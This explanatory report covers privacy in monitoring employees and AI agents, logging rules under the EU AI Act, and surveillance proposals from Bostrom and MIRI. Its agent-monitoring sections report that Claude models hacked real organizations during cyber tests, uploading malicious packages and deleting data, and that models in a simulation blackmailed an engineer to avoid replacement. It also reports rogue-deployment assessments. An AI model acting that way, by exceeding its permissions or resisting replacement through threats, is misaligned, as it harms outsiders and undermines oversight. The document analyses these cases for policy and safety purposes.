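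The software records two testers copying files from their own project at an unusual hour and can't tell them apart. Both would probably try to hide the copying, Leo because he is stealing and Maya because she fears losing her job. Asking them doesn't settle it, since Leo could say he was gathering evidence, much as Ding said he wanted a record of his work. The amount copied is a better clue when it is large, because hardly anyone needs a terabyte of weights to prove that a safety report is false, but it doesn't help when someone has copied only 40 pages.

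The most informative difference is where the files go. The federal trade secrets law under which the jury convicted Ding has an exception for people who give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. A company could build the same exception into its monitoring, with a filter like the one congressional staff wanted at the FDA. The software would neither record nor flag messages to the attorney general, the AI Office, members of Congress or an employee's lawyer. This would help a thief very little, and the company could still block transfers of model weights to anyone. Exempting lawyers is harder, since the company can't know every lawyer's address in advance and a thief could invent a lawyer. Employees could register a lawyer with an outside intermediary, who would check that the lawyer is real without telling the company which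 employee asked.

Screenshots would still capture drafts, as they did at the FDA. Monitoring can also identify someone who uses an "anonymous" channel. If Maya opens the reporting form on her work laptop, the web log may record her visit at 9:14, ten minutes before the report arrived. The company should therefore have an outside provider host the form, let staff use it from their own phones, and keep visits to it out of the logs.

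These rules would still not cover Maya's first step, copying the files to her own drive. The company has good reason to investigate that, so the choice of investigator matters. Someone outside her chain of command could hear her explanation in confidence and confirm with her lawyer that a report was under way, without telling her managers what it contains. The same person could approve or refuse any request to read her messages. Independent directors or a regulator, not management, should choose this person.

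Security staff could still take urgent steps immediately, though they may object that such a review takes time. When Google learned about Ding's startup, he was nine days from his flight, and the urgent steps were to lock his laptop and search his upload history. Neither would have to wait for the review; only reading private messages and deciding on dismissal would. Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that has already put that question to an outsider would be better prepared to answer it in court.

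Evaluators need a separate rule. A company that hires an evaluator could agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss without permission and which details they must leave out, and give copies to both the staff and the evaluator. Under such an agreement, OpenAI could have identified the term Korbak broke, or he could have shown that he broke none.

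## Monitoring AI agents that work among people

AI companies monitor the agents they run as well as their employees. An agent may take thousands of steps overnight with no one watching, so a log is often the only way to find out what it did. Companies also want logs for ordinary reasons, such as learning why an agent paid an invoice twice. But when an agent works on shared mail and files, its log also contains information about people who never used it.

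### What stored transcripts revealed

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. The company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 stored transcripts, which contain an agent's instructions, written reasoning, commands and results. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January. By then the company had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

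All four incidents happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

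A list of commands alone would have shown that these attacks happened, but Anthropic needed the full transcripts to judge why. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then studied the reasoning more closely and reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. In September it concluded that the models had been biased toward explaining away signs that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This is a good reason to record an agent's reasoning, though Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from that same reasoning in July.

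Transcripts can be kept without anyone reading them. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident known at the time, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident took about seven months to find.

Other agents have also left a test. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, describes an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and removed their normal safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets.

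### From blackmail to recklessness

Before 2026, the case for monitoring agents rested largely on simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. Each model had a harmless business goal, then faced either a threat of replacement by a newer model or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with its goal. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, which reprints the study's main findings, reports that models from every developer sometimes turned to malicious insider behavior when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* recalls the best-known scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and often threatened to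 reveal the affair.

In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper treats the study as a reason to constrain, monitor and oversee AI at work. The study shows that a model can misuse what it reads. But the researchers had closed off the ethical options, so it provides little evidence of how often an agent in a real office would do the same.

Later work points to a different danger, that models do harm by trying too hard to complete their assigned task. Anthropic found no other goals and no attempts to evade oversight in the 2026 incidents. Newer models seem less prone to this kind of harm. When Anthropic recreated the exercise that Mythos 5 had faced, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two later models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said they believed, correctly, that the recreation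 was simulated.

The blackmail scenario also contains a privacy problem. A full log of the agent's activity would include the emails about the engineer's affair, even if the agent had read them and done nothing. A reviewer checking the log to protect the engineer would therefore learn about the affair.

### One morning of sorted mail

Pieter leads a six-person repairs team at a hypothetical housing association in Rotterdam. He sets up an agent to sort the team's shared mailbox, which gets 60 messages a day. The agent reads each message, opens the tenant's file if it needs to, marks how urgent the problem is and assigns it to someone on the team. A full log of one morning might include the following:

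| What the log holds | Example | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pieter asks the agent to put anything involving a vulnerable tenant first | Pieter |
| Message read | A tenant writes that her heating has failed and that she is having chemotherapy | The tenant |
| Message read | Samira, a colleague, tells the team she will be late because she is seeing a lawyer about custody of her son | Samira and her son |
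| File opened | The tenant's repair history, with a note about rent arrears | The tenant |
| Command run | Mark the heating failure as urgent and assign it to Samira | Samira |
| Reasoning | The tenant is seriously ill and short of money, so she probably cannot pay for a hotel | The tenant |

Only Pieter has given the agent instructions. Over six months, or about 125 working days, the log would collect 7,500 messages. If a third of them come from people who have not written before, the log would include 2,500 outsiders, most of whom do not know the agent exists. Meta's recording tool similarly captured the messages of colleagues abroad.

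Samira has never used the agent either, but the log shows when the agent assigned her each repair. Once her replies reach the shared mailbox, anyone with the log can work out how long she took. The log also contains the agent's guess about the tenant's finances, which appears in no email. The guess may be wrong, and the tenant has no reason to think she should correct it.

### Whether watching software needs a justification

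A company does not need to justify recording some of what its own AI agent does. The chance that someone will read its commands will not make an agent put off an email to a union, as it might a worker, and recording which folder the agent moved a message to hardly intrudes on anyone.

The argument assumes that an agent has no privacy interest of its own. A few philosophers question the wider assumption that AI systems have no interests at all. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon matter morally. Even if they are right, it would take a further argument to show that recording such a system's work harms it.

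The argument fails for the people recorded along with the agent. The tenant's illness is in the log, and an analyst who reads her message there learns about it even though a program read the message first. The log also contains the instructions people write to the agent, so if Pieter asks it how to word a request for sick leave, whoever monitors the agent is also monitoring him.

A better defense, that the log reveals nothing the mailbox didn't already hold, is partly true for Pieter's team, since all six can open the mailbox anyway. But security analysts and perhaps a software vendor also read the log. It may survive after someone deletes the original message, and it puts the tenant's message, her file and the agent's conclusions about her in one place. Bărbulescu's messages also existed before his employer printed them, and the Strasbourg court still expected the employer to have a reason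 for reading them.

The company's argument is strongest for tests, where the people in the agent's mail are usually invented. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts mostly covered tests and training, so it was much less intrusive than its size suggests. But even a test log can contain real people's data if an agent gets outside the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data, and some of that data may now be in the transcript.

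### Article 26 and its new dates

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the organizations that use AI systems, when a system counts as high-risk. As the European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes them, deployers must have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and notify workers and their representatives if they use it at work. In the text of the article reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the log requirement covers logs that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can override the six-month minimum. Employers must inform workers before putting the system into use.

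Pieter's agent is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant for hiring or dismissing people, for allocating work based on their behavior or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance. Sorting repairs by urgency is none of these. But if the agent started giving more repairs to whoever answered fastest, it could well become high-risk, and so could a separate program that used the agent's log to rate the team.

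The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July. Article 26 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems on that list, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change.

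The delay has limited effect because the GDPR already obliges the housing association to tell staff and tenants how it uses their data, and to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes deployers' duties as a natural extension of data protection and employment law. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is in tension with the GDPR's limit, but the two can be reconciled because the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems record events does not extend to keeping a copy of every email an agent has read.

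People also have a right to a copy of their data, and the more a log holds, the more work each request takes. If the tenant asks for hers, the association has to search the agent's log as well as her file. It must also take care not to harm other people's rights, so it would have to remove Samira's message about her son if that appears in the same record as the tenant's data.

Works councils, which are elected to represent employees in many European companies, also have a say in monitoring. Under the Dutch Works Councils Act, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce a system that is intended or suitable for monitoring employees' attendance, behavior or performance. An agent's log may well be suitable for this even if nobody intends it, because it shows how fast Samira works. If the council refuses, the employer can ask a court for permission. The AI Act does not remove these rights.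 Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text still lets member states give workers stronger protection and encourage collective agreements that do the same. These protections do not cover the tenants, who have no council.

### What AI companies have published

Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that software checked a sample of its coding agents' actions for more than 90 percent of employees. The software flagged thousands of actions a week, and people read about 20 transcripts. They found nothing in real use that would have contributed significantly to sabotage. By the August report, people were reading about 50 a week, according to rud.is, but the review still did not cover all of the company's agents.

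The August report also describes an incident that Anthropic cannot fully explain because it has no log. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The main agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the review now covered most other internal uses of the company's most advanced agents. It also acknowledged that the company had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the fact.

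According to the February report, a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of the review, for example because their agents handled users' data in ways that required privacy protections the software could not yet provide. Anthropic was right to see the problem, but the opt-out means that nobody reviews some of the agents with access to the most sensitive material. It would be better to improve the privacy of the review so that it can include those agents.

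Other companies have shown more to an outside evaluator than to the public. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI told the nonprofit METR how they used and monitored agents internally. METR concluded that those agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The companies could redact or anonymize what they disclosed, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so an employee at one of the four can't use the report to learn how much of her own work the reviewers see.

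Customers' agents leave records with the AI company too. When Pieter's agent reads the tenant's message, it sends the text to the company that runs the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that for its most capable models, the company keeps customers' inputs and the model's answers for at least 30 days by default, and that automated systems check them for harmful content. The company then deletes the data unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that when the policy began in June, the terms also said the company would not train on this data and would log any human access to it.

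Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. rud.is adds that the company caught several attacks this way in which someone had used a customer's stolen account against that customer. This benefits the customer, but the tenant's diagnosis is now stored in two places, and she has probably never heard of one of them. Anthropic has begun to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Some eligible customers can also choose zero retention for a limited time. For a housing association, customer-held storage seems clearly better, because it allows the same checks without leaving a second copy of tenants' messages at the AI company.

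### Four limits on agent logs

The easiest limit is to give the agent its own account. If it works under Pieter's login, the association's security software will record that Pieter opened 40 tenant files in three minutes at six in the morning. This would distort the record of his normal behavior and might make him a suspect. With a separate account, the security team can watch the agent closely without watching Pieter, and can give it access only to the repairs mailbox. Someone has to remove such accounts when nobody needs them. Anthropic, for example, recently reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data. But a separate account doesn't protect the tenants' privacy, because the log still contains their messages.

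A log limited to the task protects them much more. For each step, it could record the time, the number of the message or file, the action and the result, but leave out the text. If the agent sends a tenant's file to the wrong contractor, the log shows which file went where and when, which is enough to call the contractor and warn the tenant. To find out why it happened, Pieter can usually open the original message in the mailbox. The log is not enough when someone has deleted that message, or when the explanation lies in the agent's reasoning, as it did in Anthropic's incidents.

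The association could deal with part of that difficulty by keeping the full record for a brief period and the short log for longer. It has to choose periods that allow for problems discovered late. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the April incident in July, and with a six-month limit it would have missed the January one. But a company can keep test transcripts for years with little harm to anyone's privacy, which is not true of tenants' mail. For Pieter's agent, 30 days of full records and a year of short logs would be a reasonable start, with an exception that preserves the full record once someone reports a problem.

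A ban on using the log to evaluate staff does not weaken security. The log would be a tempting but poor measure of how fast each person works. Samira, for example, may take longest because the agent gives her the hardest repairs. The ban should not protect someone who uses the agent to do wrong. If Pieter told it to forward tenants' files to a buyer, investigating him would be what the log is for. A promise not to evaluate staff with the log is not enough, as the exposure of Meta's recordings showed. Managers should have no access to the log, and the association could write the ban into an agreement with its works council, which can then enforce it.

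The task-limited log matters most of the four where an agent handles outsiders' messages. The staff can bargain over accounts, retention and evaluation through their works council, but the tenants depend on what the association decides not to record.

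## Proposals to monitor everyone: Bostrom's argument and its critics

Employers and AI companies monitor their workers and users, as well as people who write to those workers or users. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a reason to monitor everyone on Earth. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back, because a technology can't be uninvented. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

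Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make a bomb.

### From easy bombs to preventive policing

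The part of his argument that concerns surveillance has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it may eventually let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with things they can easily get.
2. A few people would do so even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".
3. Research bans, secrecy, limits on materials and the threat of punishment may all fail to stop them.
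4. Governments would then have to stop nearly every attempt in advance, which could require close monitoring of everyone in every country.
5. There is therefore a reason to build that capacity, and the reason gets stronger the more likely such a technology is.

Surveillance matters less for the other dangers Bostrom considers. For example, if a new weapon rewards whichever country strikes first, the problem is governments' incentives, and he thinks the world would need much stronger global governance.

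To show what intensive monitoring might look like, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software interprets the footage as it arrives and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors, which include most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and software and people watch the officers.

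Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, the whole scheme would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks savings on police, courts and prisons might more than cover it. The $140 figure illustrates what would be affordable, and he does not show that anyone could run the scheme at that price.

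### What Bostrom endorses

Futurism reported that Bostrom argues mass surveillance "will be necessary". He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what general protection against black balls would require. He gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could use it. In the paper he calls his case pro tanto, meaning it counts in favor of surveillance but other considerations may outweigh it, and he offers no overall verdict. When a reader made a similar point about Maxwell Tabarrok's critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok conceded that some of its language had been sloppy.

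Still, critics can fairly treat the paper as policy advice as well as a thought experiment. Bostrom argues that a black ball might come with only hours or days of warning, too little time to build a surveillance system, and he tells readers with influence over policing that fundamental changes there "may be the only way" to get general protection. His more immediate suggestions are much milder, and include background checks for staff in certain biology labs and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

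### Where the steps are weak

Nobody knows whether the first step is true. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, restates it as the question of whether "recipes for ruin" exist. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom considers the matter open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists. That possibility gives him a reason for the scheme, but only a weak one if the chance is slight, and the scheme would reduce privacy from the first day.

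Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea. But Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people, would use an easily obtained weapon of mass destruction whatever the punishment. Because a new weapon might take anywhere from one attacker to thousands to devastate civilization, he guesses that halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

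The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the third step considers too few alternatives. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as almost random. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead toward danger and act before anyone invents a dangerous technology. Even an incomplete map would be useful, but a good one would also show an attacker where to look. Szilard faces the same dilemma in Bostrom's example, because he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining what worries him.

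The fourth step requires software to find extremely rare people, so it has the same base-rate problem. Even the 99 percent detector from the earlier examples would flag 80 million innocent people worldwide, or about 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people per plotter, which is one hundredth of the number this detector would flag.

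It would also miss 80 of the 8,000 plotters. With easy nukes, the scheme would still be enormously beneficial, because 80 cities would be lost instead of thousands. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, missing 80 people would be a complete failure. The scheme would work worst against the weapons that most justify it. Bostrom accepts that success depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and whether the preparations look different from ordinary behavior. For example, someone handling glass, metal and a battery could be building a weapon or repairing a flashlight.

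### Tyranny and the people who watch

The gravest objection, which Bostrom himself raises, is that such a system could protect a despotic government from rebellion. It could also let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people more guarded in what they say. The danger is greater because the system would have to be global. A country whose constitution protected privacy too strongly to take part would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, so a dissident would have nowhere to go. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might also never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

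If the software sent one ten-minute clip per person per month for human review, the system would need about eight million full-time officers, any of whom might blackmail a neighbor or follow a former partner. One alternative Bostrom suggests is to show each clip, anonymized, to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities only if at least ten of them see cause for concern. This would take power away from the officers, but 100 strangers would see each clip.

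*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that remedies for existential risk do more harm than good. Ćirković gives a specific reason to expect this: totalitarian rule may create people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though the idea is plausible. But if Bostrom is right that halving the number of such people would hardly reduce the risk, doubling it should hardly increase the risk either.

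Bostrom has three replies to the fear of tyranny. Governments could build the system but leave it mostly switched off. A careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. And some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting if the system could prevent a catastrophe.

The first reply is weak because whoever takes power next would control the system, as Bostrom partly admits when he calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". The second assumes that later governments will keep the careful project's rules, although they would be most tempted to drop them in a panic. The third is reasonable if a specific black ball is identified. Until then it is hard to reconcile with proportionality, because no narrower measure can match a system meant to stop every danger that anyone might discover.

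### Answering one permitted question

The best safeguard Bostrom proposes is "structured transparency", which would give each decision-maker only the information they need and require several independent parties to agree before the system runs. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing predetermined rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they may do with it.

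One of their examples is a researcher who wants the average weight of newborns in a city. If hospitals send her their records, they lose control of the copy. They could instead run the calculation themselves and send her only the average.

That alone would not protect every baby's privacy. Suppose she learns that 100 babies average 3,400 grams, then asks for the average without one baby and gets 3,405. The missing baby must weigh 340,000 minus 337,095, or 2,905 grams. Differential privacy makes this calculation unreliable by adding a small random error to each answer. Other tools can prove that the records are genuine and that the hospitals ran the right calculation. The hospitals could also share control with, say, a patients' group that has to approve each new question.

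These tools have practical limits. Trask and colleagues note that calculating on encrypted data takes a lot of computing power even for simple tasks, and that in 2020 the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. Someone also has to choose which questions to permit, so Trask and colleagues advise asking for whom a flow of information is "ideal".

Surveillance is a harder case than medical statistics because its purpose is to single people out, and adding random errors to hide individuals would defeat that purpose. Structured transparency could stop officers from browsing everyone's footage, but they would still see footage of the 80 million people wrongly flagged, because it could not make the detector more accurate. Requiring several bodies to approve each search would restrain a rogue officer, but not a government that appoints all of those bodies.

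### Watching buyers, chips and researchers

Narrower proposals focus on one dangerous technology and the people who could misuse it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the US government to make companies that rent out computing power check who their largest customers are, much as banks do. They would set the computing threshold for these checks high enough to leave out customers who are not building the most advanced AI, and adjust it over time.

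Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a global moratorium.

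| Proposal | Who is watched | What is recorded | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for computing | Customers who buy enough to train a frontier model | Customer records, with reports to the government on high-risk customers | A research proposal; US officials proposed related rules for foreign customers in 2024 |
| Identity checks for models | Organizations that want access to certain advanced models | A representative's government ID | A company practice, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 |
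| MIRI draft, chips | Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Location, type, number and serial numbers, plus how the owners use the chips | A draft that no government has adopted |
| MIRI draft, research | People who have done restricted AI research or work in neighboring fields | Interviews and employment status, with auditors inside some organizations | Part of the same draft |

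Identity checks are the easiest of these to justify. They affect few people, and a provider already knows how much computing it sells to each customer. But a provider cannot tell from a name what a customer intends, and a determined buyer could use a front company or split an order among several providers.

Chip monitoring also intrudes little on private life. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors could use cameras and measure power consumption. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would let a data center run existing models but make large-scale training impractical. This would not require anyone to read users' conversations. For runs between the two limits, however, inspectors would get supervised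 access to all the training data, which may include personal information.

The draft's restrictions on research are much more intrusive, but they keep the monitoring of chips narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could do with one chip what had taken 27, and inspectors might have to start checking home computers. So the draft bans research that would make training much more efficient and has officials keep track of the people who could do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. That is a tiny group compared with eight billion people, but it would include many who had broken no rule and had only chosen a field close to a forbidden one.

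Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would threaten freedom far more. That answer is only as strong as the case that superintelligence is close and that this agreement is the best way to stop it. Scher and colleagues start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for the treaty "far less fully" than for the danger, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). They also wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist.

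The draft protects whistleblowers well in some respects, voiding secrecy contracts that would stop them from reporting violations and offering them and their families asylum. But it has a serious flaw. One clause allows the coalition's technical body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, while another requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese data center, the Chinese government could receive her report. The drafters could fix this by exempting whistleblowers' identities, and any details that would reveal them, from the sharing rule.
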